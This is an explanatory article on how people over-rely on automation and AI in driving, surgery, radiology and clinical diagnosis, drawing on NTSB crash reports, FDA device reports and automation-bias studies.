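# Overreliance on AI in dangerous work: how it causes harm, and how oversight and accountability can address it

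## What overreliance on AI means in dangerous work

Overreliance on AI means accepting what an automated system recommends or does when it is wrong or has reached its limits. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no record that the driver or the car's automation braked or steered just before the fatal impact. According to the findings quoted in Collision Repair Mag, the navigation system had probably distracted the driver, and the distraction stemmed from "overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system".

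The NTSB reported that another motorist had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda. A person watching the road could therefore deal with the hazard. Designers and regulators count on such a person to catch an automated system's errors, and overreliance removes that safeguard. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined cars, airliners and missile defences and concluded that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

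### Decision aids and supervised automation

A decision aid recommends or highlights something and leaves the action to a person. An example is the TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use in sinus operations. Its software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy, calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses, and shows where the instruments are inside the head. The surgeon moves the instruments, and must compare the display with the anatomy in view and stop if the two disagree.

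Supervised automation acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when it fails. In a chemical plant, for example, a controller may hold a reactor at a set temperature by opening and closing a coolant valve. The operator has nothing to do while the controller works properly. If it starts responding to a faulty sensor, the operator must notice and operate the valve by hand. This return of control to a person is called a takeover. The same control room may also contain a decision aid, such as software that recommends a new temperature for the operator to check and enter, so the distinction depends on the function rather than the machine.

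Partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road, is supervised automation too. SAE International, a professional engineering association, places it at Level 2 on a scale of six:

- Level 0 has no driving automation.
- Level 1 controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2 controls both, under the driver's constant supervision.
- Level 3 drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the system requests it.
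- Level 4 needs no human intervention within the conditions for which its makers designed it.
- Level 5 needs none anywhere.

"Hands-free" means that a Level 2 driver may take their hands off the wheel, but they are still as responsible for the driving as before. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), that responsibility includes monitoring the automation, keeping track of the traffic, understanding the system's limitations and being ready to take full control at any time. The report examines a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the paved area before an exit and hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who was probably distracted by a mobile phone game, did not respond and died.

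A decision aid leaves people more time to correct a mistake than supervised automation does. A surgeon who doubts the aid can usually pause, because nothing happens until the surgeon acts. Supervised automation continues with its mistake until somebody intervenes, and a car at 71 mph travels about 32 metres every second.

### Reliance, overreliance and underreliance

Whether a person has relied on a system too much depends on whether the system was right. The system can be right or wrong, and the person can rely on it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

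| | Person accepts the output or lets the system act | Person rejects the output or overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong or outside its limits** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The absence of an alarm counts as an output here, so an operator who takes it to mean that all is well has accepted what the system indicated.

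The vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, still uses both words and defines appropriate reliance as relying on automation only when its information is accurate. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers, rather than the operators themselves, introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance.

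Underreliance can be just as dangerous, and it often develops for sensible reasons. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a plant has a dangerous leak in one hour out of 10,000, and its alarm detects 99% of leaks but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, the alarm will sound about once for a leak and about 100 times when there is none. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about 99% of the times it sounds, but will also ignore the warning of a real leak.

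The table is easier to fill in afterwards than at the time, when the person does not know which row applies. Even afterwards, an accident investigation cannot fully settle what the automation contributed. A second fatal crash involving the same Ford system happened in Philadelphia eight days after the one in San Antonio. The NTSB found overreliance on the system, together with alcohol, probable phone use and a speed about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Drunk and distracted people also crash cars without automation, so finding out what a system changes requires comparing people who have it with people who do not.

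### Why heavy use is not the same as overreliance

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared how 80 students performed in a simple flight simulation with or without an automated aid. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of them, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt 88 times, no prompt six times and a wrong instruction six times.

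The aided students did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the unaided students. They relied heavily on the aid, and for most events they were right to. But on the six events where the aid was silent, they missed an average of 2.44 (about 41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). On the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though it contradicted instruments they knew were accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

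A system can improve people's average performance and cause them to over-rely on it at the same time. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm each error does. On Skitka's figures, the aid prevented about 11 errors on the 88 events where it was right and added about six on the 12 events where it failed. If each added error did more than about 1.8 times the harm of each prevented error, the students would have been safer without the aid, even though they scored higher with it. This could happen in dangerous work, because a system may fail in the unusual conditions where mistakes do the most harm.

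The students estimated on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They thought it less reliable than it was and still made errors by following it, which suggests that a general warning that a system is fallible may not help much. However, these were undergraduates at a desk, where nobody could be hurt, and the rates may not carry over to trained staff.

### Bias, complacency and the errors they produce

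Overreliance names an outcome. Researchers use other words for the tendencies that lead to it and for the errors that follow.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. Complacency is checking a system too little because it has usually worked. When a second gauge contradicts the computer, a complacent operator misses it because he never reads the gauge, while a biased operator reads it and still follows the computer. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), noted that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and proposed a single model for both. In their review, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Specialists still disagree on how far to separate the two, and Romeo and Conti treat the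 terms as interchangeable. They are worth separating for safety because a clearer second gauge may help an operator who reads it and discounts it, but won't help one who has stopped looking.

A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, such as when a surgeon advances an instrument along a path that the display wrongly shows as clear. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, such as when a plant operator overlooks rising pressure because no alarm has sounded. Kahn and colleagues class the typical failure of drivers with partial driving automation as an omission error, in which the driver does not act because the car has given no alert.

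Overreliance can have causes outside the user. A nurse may follow a system against her own judgement because her hospital disciplines staff for overriding it, and a driver whose car gives no sign of reaching its limits has little basis for judging when to stop relying on it. Kahn and colleagues therefore look for causes in the design of the system and the organisation that uses it, as well as in the individual.

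### What machine learning adds to an old problem

People overrelied on machines long before machine learning. After the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for more than a day, until it ran aground. Since then, automation has changed in the range of tasks it covers and in how it fails.

In surgery, AI mostly advises and records. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, in surgery and elsewhere in medicine, twice the number it had allowed through 2022. Systems that operate by themselves are at an earlier stage. The examples of autonomous surgery in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*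 (2026), a review of the field, are a robot that joined sections of intestine in pigs and another that performed gallbladder surgery on pig tissue outside the body. The review describes AI's effect on surgery so far as limited, but predicts that surgeons will move towards supervision and high-level decisions. Surgery would then face the problem of supervised automation too.

Consumers can already buy cars with supervised automation. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes were 2022 models that allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel. In process plants, engineers can use machine learning to predict equipment faults, recommend settings and, in some units, adjust the controls directly.

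Errors are harder to anticipate in machine-learning systems than in conventional controllers. Engineers write a conventional controller's rules and can, at least in principle, list the conditions in which those rules stop working. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, so engineers have no list of rules from which to work out its limits. According to the surgical review, developers have trained many surgical models on only dozens of cases, which makes their performance on other patients doubtful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, as "jagged": the leading systems do some difficult tasks very well and fail at some simple ones. People can normally trust a colleague who handles hard cases well to handle easy ones, but that inference is unsafe with these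 systems.

The way AI presents its output can also mislead. A colleague's hesitation gives some warning of doubt, but a language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, and a navigation display can show a wrong position as sharply as a right one. Adding an explanation does not reliably help. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or even too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

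Experience with a system is a reasonable guide to when to trust it, as long as the system stays the same. Kahn and colleagues observe that drivers learn what their cars can do in an ad hoc way, sometimes just from an over-the-air software update with written notes, and that they don't have to pass an exam on these updates.

TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. Before that change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and late 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least 10 people. The FDA cautions that such reports cannot establish a cause, and the company that now owns TruDi denies any credible link between the AI and harm. Nobody can compare the rates before and after the change without knowing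 the number of operations in each period. The case shows how hard it is to tell whether a familiar device is still as safe after an update as its users remember.

### Why intellectual property is a separate question

Overreliance on AI in dangerous work injures patients, drivers, plant workers and bystanders when a system produces a wrong output or action and nobody corrects it. The remedies are better systems, better working practices and people with the time and skill to intervene. These harms differ from those in intellectual property disputes, which make up much of the public argument about AI. Those disputes concern whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, who owns what the models produce, and who must pay for a licence or a patent. The injured party is an author, inventor or company whose property was used without permission, and payment, a licence or a court order to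 stop can put that right.

Whether an AI system respects intellectual property and whether people can safely rely on it are separate questions. A surgical navigation system trained only on licensed images can still show an instrument in the wrong place, and a surgeon who trusts it can damage an artery. A system may also perform safely even though it learned from infringing data, and its developer would still owe the owners of that data whatever the law requires. A court order in a copyright case might force a company to withdraw or retrain a model. The retrained version would need its own safety tests, and the order would not be evidence of how often surgeons, drivers or operators accept the model's mistakes. The two subjects overlap when companies claim secrecy over the records of an accident, because investigators need those records to establish what the system did and what the person could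 have known.

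## How clinicians come to follow wrong advice

Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small cuts, guided by video from a camera inside the abdomen. They have to cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, but leave the common bile duct whole because it carries bile from the liver to the gut. The two can look alike. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of major bile duct injury at about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. They cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% mainly to a visual illusion and only a few to poor technique alone. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and then dissects competently towards the wrong structure.

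Software that labels the anatomy could therefore prevent some of these injuries. But a wrong label would give the surgeon the same false picture as the illusion does.

### From a coloured overlay to a cut

GoNoGoNet, a decision aid for gallbladder removal, overlays green on tissue it classifies as safe to dissect and red on tissue it classifies as unsafe. In a trial whose registration Syfrah reproduces, the overlay appears on a monitor in the operating room, and the surgeon can ask the staff to turn it off. Suppose it puts green over inflamed tissue that hides the common bile duct.

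The colour draws the surgeon's eye to the patch and away from the rest of the picture. It may also appear before the surgeon has settled on an interpretation, and so influence the judgement. Psychologists call this pull towards an early suggestion anchoring. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples once alone and once with AI support. The AI's figure had a moderate weight in a statistical model that treated each final answer as a weighted average of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. If a pathologist would answer 40% alone, the AI shows 70%, and its weight is, say, 0.3, the answer becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49%, which is nine points closer to the AI's figure even though the pathologist has rejected that figure and may feel independent of it.

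The surgeon could check the green patch by the standard method, which is to clear the triangle between the ducts and the liver, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder. This takes time, and Cosma and colleagues note that severe inflammation can make it unsafe or impossible. Difficult operations are also rare in the data used to build these systems, so the overlay may be least accurate in the patients whose anatomy is hardest for the surgeon to check.

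Time pressure makes checking even harder. In Aubreville's experiment, the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure, and their performance fell further when they relied on it. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often, though with 28 people a modest increase could have gone unnoticed. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that a probability displayed to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

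Clinicians may accept an AI's advice without feeling that they have made a decision. A surgeon, for example, can accept a green patch simply by continuing to dissect. Experience gives some protection, since the more experienced experts in Aubreville's study depended less on the AI. But the experts who felt more confident while using it also relied on it more. The study cannot show whether confidence led to reliance or the other way round, but a clinician's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether the advice has influenced them.

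### What clinicians did when the advice was wrong

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested overlays like these in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, 19 surgeons judged suggested incisions on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a working system. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions they saw (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

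The surgeons were poor at telling good overlays from bad, accepting the good ones only 16 percentage points more often. They made the right choice 65.4% of the time. If that figure counts both correct acceptances and correct rejections, about 69% of the overlays must have been correct, so a surgeon who accepted every one without looking would have scored slightly higher. The surgeons' scrutiny therefore achieved little, though this does not make blind acceptance safer, because following a wrong line can do much more harm than refusing a right one.

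The result from still frames may not carry over to an operating theatre, where a surgeon can move the camera, pull on the tissue or wait. The sample is also small. With 71 decisions, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way even if the decisions were independent, which they were not, because the same surgeons made several each. Acceptance counts alone also do not prove automation bias, because some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong line without any overlay.

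Recording people's own judgement separately avoids that last problem. Aubreville did this and found a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning correct independent judgements that wrong AI advice overturned. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. These figures are much lower than 60.6% partly because they exclude everyone who would have been wrong anyway.

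Dratsch and colleagues ran a larger test of wrong advice in 2023, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the test. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggested grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

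| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that looked only at those cases would not notice that its novices were much worse than its experts at resisting a bad suggestion. Even the experts got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestions were wrong.

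The least experienced clinicians may also gain the most from AI. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study of gallbladder surgery, tested trainees with five or six years of postgraduate experience. Without the software, they identified the gallbladder's surface with 62% accuracy, and trainees who used it were more precise. A hospital that kept such a tool from novices would lose much of its benefit.

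Sánchez warns against treating the mammography figures as an estimate of what happens in clinics. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, which might have made the radiologists careless. The fake AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, which could have made them more suspicious than usual. These distortions would work in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which was stronger. It does establish that radiologists can abandon a judgement they are capable of making.

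In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Clinicians may therefore defer to a machine out of an ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure. AI differs in scale, because a flaw in widely used software can mislead clinicians in many hospitals at once.

### Advice from a chatbot

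Sánchez suggests that a chatbot's advice takes much more work to check than a mark on an image, because the clinician has to evaluate an argument. A radiologist can look again at a highlighted spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial of whether trained users can resist bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a chatbot's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three cases. Graders who did not know which group each physician was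 in scored the answers, and the physicians exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately than the others.

The trial shows that the course did not fully protect these physicians from following wrong advice. It cannot show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. It is also unclear why the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants when Sánchez counts 44 randomised.

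Another preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, reports a larger and more extreme result. In the study, which Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, 225 physicians read neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made that choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The study measures vulnerability to sabotage, and ordinary errors may be less persuasive because nobody designed them to persuade.

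Surgeons also overrate chatbot answers that no one has tampered with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated how five language models handled 15 complex cardiac cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. The models scored 0.920 for understanding the scenario but 0.507 for patient safety. A reader who sees that a model understood the case can easily assume that its plan is safe too.

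Physicians can also rely too little on a chatbot. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to use much of the model's help. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why. Clinicians therefore have trouble telling when to trust AI, which leads to both overreliance and underreliance.

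### Findings that the system does not mention

Making clinicians compare each suggestion with the evidence before they act helps guard against commission errors, in which they follow a wrong mark. When they miss something because the system did not flag it, an omission error, there is no mark to check. To guard against this, someone has to search the whole image or patient whether or not the system has flagged anything.

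Readers using AI can miss cancers they would have found alone. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, 10 readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. Lack of skill cannot explain the difference, because the same readers examined the same cases both times. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

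Sweden's MASAI trial, which was much larger, gives some reassurance. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If relying on the software had made them overlook many cancers it had not marked, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate of these later cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, although the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists may still miss some unmarked cancers in such a programme, but in this trial the benefits seem to have at least made up for any such misses.

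MASAI tested software on the disease it was built to find, but omissions are harder to catch when the serious finding lies outside the system's task. Sánchez also describes a trial at stroke centres of software that searches brain scans for a blockage in a large vessel and messages the treatment team when it detects one. The software shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes. If a scan showed no such blockage but did show an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst, the software would work as designed and send no message. A doctor who took the lack of a message to mean that the scan was clear could miss the aneurysm.

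Developers calculate a system's accuracy only for its assigned task, so the figures do not show what it misses outside that task. Software that detects 95% of large blockages may detect no aneurysms. Clinicians therefore need to know which conditions a system does not check for as well as how accurate it is, and someone has to remain responsible for the rest of the scan.

Even when a model is used for its intended task, the lack of an alert may mean very little. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Combined with its 83% specificity, those figures imply that about 6.6% of all patients had sepsis, compared with about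 5.4% of patients with no alert, so the lack of an alert gave doctors almost no reason to relax.

Lowering the threshold for alerts would catch more cases, but the extra false alarms could push staff towards underreliance.

Overlays may also cause omissions by interfering with an expert's own search. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* describes a randomised study in which surgeons watched videos of real injuries with or without an AI overlay called EUREKA. For one video, 70.4% of certified surgeons with the overlay recognised the injury, compared with 84.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and among uncertified surgeons the overlay group did better. The paper describes the idea that overlays distract experts as speculative. The idea is worth testing properly because hospitals rely on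 those experts to notice the software's mistakes.

### How many wrong suggestions get through

A simple calculation connects the acceptance rates with the accuracy of a system. Let *a* be the share of suggestions that are correct, *w* the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians accept, and *r* the share of correct suggestions that they reject. Then, for every 100 suggestions:

- wrong suggestions accepted = 100(1 − *a*)*w*
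- correct suggestions rejected = 100*ar*

In the experiment by Morais and colleagues, the share of wrong suggestions accepted (*w*) was 0.606, and the share of correct suggestions rejected (*r*) was 0.231. At these rates, if a system that is right 90% of the time made 100 suggestions, surgeons would accept about 6 of the 10 wrong ones and reject about 21 of the 90 correct ones. They would act on about 75 suggestions, of which 8% would be wrong, compared with 10% if they accepted every suggestion. When a surgeon rejected a suggestion, it would be correct about five times out of six.

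| System's accuracy | Wrong suggestions accepted, per 100 | Correct suggestions rejected, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 16 |
| 90% | 6 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 23 |

In the table, *w* and *r* stay the same at every level of accuracy, but people's behaviour would probably change. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to check, so *w* may rise, and *r* may fall because they object less often. If accuracy rose from 90% to 92% while *w* rose from 0.61 to 0.76, surgeons would follow about as many wrong suggestions as before. A larger improvement is harder to cancel out. At 95% accuracy, only five in every 100 suggestions are wrong, so even surgeons who accepted every wrong one would follow fewer than the six at 90%.

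A rise in *w* can also be reasonable. Suppose a surgeon answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and an aid does so 99% of the time, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree 108 times, and the aid will be right in 99 of those. A surgeon who always defers to the aid when they disagree will be right 11 times out of 12, but will give up a correct answer in the other nine cases. More willpower would not help, because overriding the aid at random would do more harm than good. The surgeon needs further evidence that distinguishes those nine cases from the other 99.

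These counts do not measure how many patients were injured. A surgeon who rejects a correct suggestion may cut along another safe line, or stop to look more closely and lose only a few minutes. The rejection matters when it leads to a worse cut or delays urgent treatment. A surgeon who accepts a wrong suggestion may notice the mistake as the dissection continues.

Even so, a small fraction of harmful errors would matter in an operation this safe. Suppose that three in every 1,000 operations result in a major bile duct injury, and that the aid makes one suggestion per operation, with six in 100 suggestions both wrong and accepted. If one in 50 of those led to a major injury, the aid would add about 1.2 injuries per 1,000 operations, an increase of 40%. It might also prevent more injuries than it adds. Finding out would take a very large trial. By the usual statistical standards, detecting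 a rise from 3 to 4.2 injuries per 1,000 requires about 39,000 operations in each group.

No one has run such a trial. Of the 39 studies of these systems that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 went no further than offline tests or validation on the developers' own data, and only one followed a system after deployment. None showed that AI reduced bile duct injuries. Surgeons who use these systems today therefore cannot know whether the systems prevent more errors than they introduce.

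### The TruDi injuries

TruDi, the sinus-surgery navigation system described earlier, has been used on patients, and the reports about it are much harder to interpret than an experiment. Blaze Media's opinion column *Would you want AI making decisions for your doctor* (2026) relays details from Reuters' investigation. In many of the reported events, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

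Injured patients have sued. One lawsuit, in Dallas, claims that TruDi "misled and misdirected" a surgeon, who then cut a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Another alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before its maker added AI. TruDi's current owner denies any link to the injuries.

The FDA received roughly ten times as many reports per year after the maker added AI as before. More operations could account for some of the increase, and hospitals may be more likely to report problems with a device already known for them. Lawsuits and news coverage can also prompt reports, and several reports may describe one event. Even an accurate count of injuries would not establish their cause, because surgeons sometimes damage arteries near the sinuses without using a navigation system. An investigator would need to know where the instrument was, where the display showed it,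 whether the AI or another part of the system caused any difference, and whether the surgeon acted on the displayed position.

Those answers would also show whether overreliance was involved. Suppose the display shows the instrument a centimetre from its true position. A surgeon can check the display by touching the pointer to a landmark visible through the endoscope, such as a ridge of bone. If the display doesn't match and the surgeon carries on anyway, that is overreliance that someone in the room could have prevented.

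The carotid artery, however, runs behind a wall of bone at the back of the sinuses, so surgeons use navigation to avoid what the endoscope cannot show them. If the display is accurate at the visible landmark but wrong at the artery, the surgeon may make the recommended check, get a reassuring result and still cut in the wrong place. More vigilance would not prevent that mistake, and blaming the surgeon for inattention would leave the device's fault uncorrected for the next patient.

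Clinicians cannot detect some faults by checking individual cases, however carefully they do it. Doctors using the Epic Sepsis Model saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see that it was missing two-thirds of the cases. Sánchez also describes an algorithm that many American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict spending because they assumed that sicker people cost more. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. The scores predicted cost accurately, and a doctor could not tell from a score that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Researchers found the fault by comparing scores with illness across 49,618 patients.

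## Why drivers stop watching automation that usually works

A driver using partial driving automation may have nothing to accept or reject for an entire trip, unlike a surgeon who reviews each suggestion from a decision aid. The car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches for rare mistakes. People are poor at this kind of watching, and a more reliable system can make them worse at it.

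### How looking away becomes a habit

Suppose a woman buys a car that can steer itself on highways. In the first week she watches the road as closely as if she were steering. The car handles every bend and slows for every truck, so her watching never changes what happens. She gets more from looking at a message or the navigation screen. She looks away for two seconds, then for five, and nothing goes wrong. After a few months, looking away has become a habit. When the car meets something it cannot handle, she may well not be watching the road.

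Drivers learn from experience to trust the automation, but its failures are too rare for one driver's experience to reveal them. Suppose one long glance away from the road in a million coincides with a hazard the car misses, and a driver takes 20 such glances on each of 500 trips a year. Her chance of crashing that year is about 1%. About 99 in 100 such drivers would finish the year with no sign that anything was wrong, but a million of them would have about 10,000 crashes.

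As with surgical overlays, people may check a more reliable system less and so cancel out the improvement. Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles and the driver is looking away 10% of the time, which leads to one crash every 100,000 miles. If engineers reduce failures to one every 50,000 miles but the driver then looks away 60% of the time, there will be one crash about every 83,000 miles, which is slightly worse.

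Drivers on real roads behave roughly like this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its full report on the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, cites several studies in which drivers did more unrelated things and looked away for longer with partial automation than without it. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more of this behavior with a manufacturer's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), owners of cars from three manufacturers thought it was safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving manually.

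### What the laboratory experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. In 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel, and monitor engine gauges, all at the same time. Automation corrected most of the engine faults, but participants had to notice and correct the ones it missed.

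For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every 10 minutes. Participants whose automation stayed constant detected about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose automation kept changing. Constant reliability, even at a mediocre level, seems to have led people to stop checking.

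In a second experiment, the participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they were able to see the failures, and had missed them in the first experiment because they were also attending to the joystick and the fuel. A driver could treat watching the road as the only task, but a phone or a navigation screen easily becomes a second one.

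Even the better automation in this experiment missed one fault in eight, far more than anyone would tolerate in a car. The experiment therefore cannot show how often drivers miss failures that occur once in many thousands of miles, though they would have even less reason to check for those.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained such results in terms of attention. People have limited attention to divide among their tasks, and they give less of it to a task that a machine has handled well. When nothing bad follows, they shift still more attention elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Telling drivers to concentrate is unlikely to work for long if they find on every trip that nothing goes wrong when they don't.

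### San Antonio: glances that were too short

The driver in the San Antonio crash had bought his car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles, and understood BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. At 9:48 p.m., about half an hour into his trip, he was following directions to a charging station. The car was traveling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit.

The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the stationary Honda for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds. At 74 mph, a car travels about 165 metres in five seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked as hard as this kind of car can on a dry road would have stopped in about 110 metres.

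BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. If he looks away from the road for five straight seconds, it warns him with a message and usually a chime. The system warned this driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. A recorder captured the last five seconds before impact. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed and are approximate because the camera logged his gaze only five times a second.

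| Where the driver was looking | For how long | Distance from the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and entertainment screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 metres |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 metres |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 40 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

When he first looked up, hard braking might just have avoided the crash. By the second time, he was too close to stop.

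Such short glances can be enough to spot a hazard when people expect one. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard and people could spot it in less than half a second. But when Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, participants who saw each scene briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Driving on a quiet highway at night is much closer to the second experiment. The rarity of hazards therefore affects both how often people look and what they notice when they do.

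The monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further warning. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer, so he could prevent the alarm by looking up briefly every few seconds. His glances at the screen took up four of the last five seconds, though none exceeded the two-second maximum that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends to designers of in-car screens.

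The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. A driver who keeps glancing up may well believe that, even when each glance is too short to take in what is ahead.

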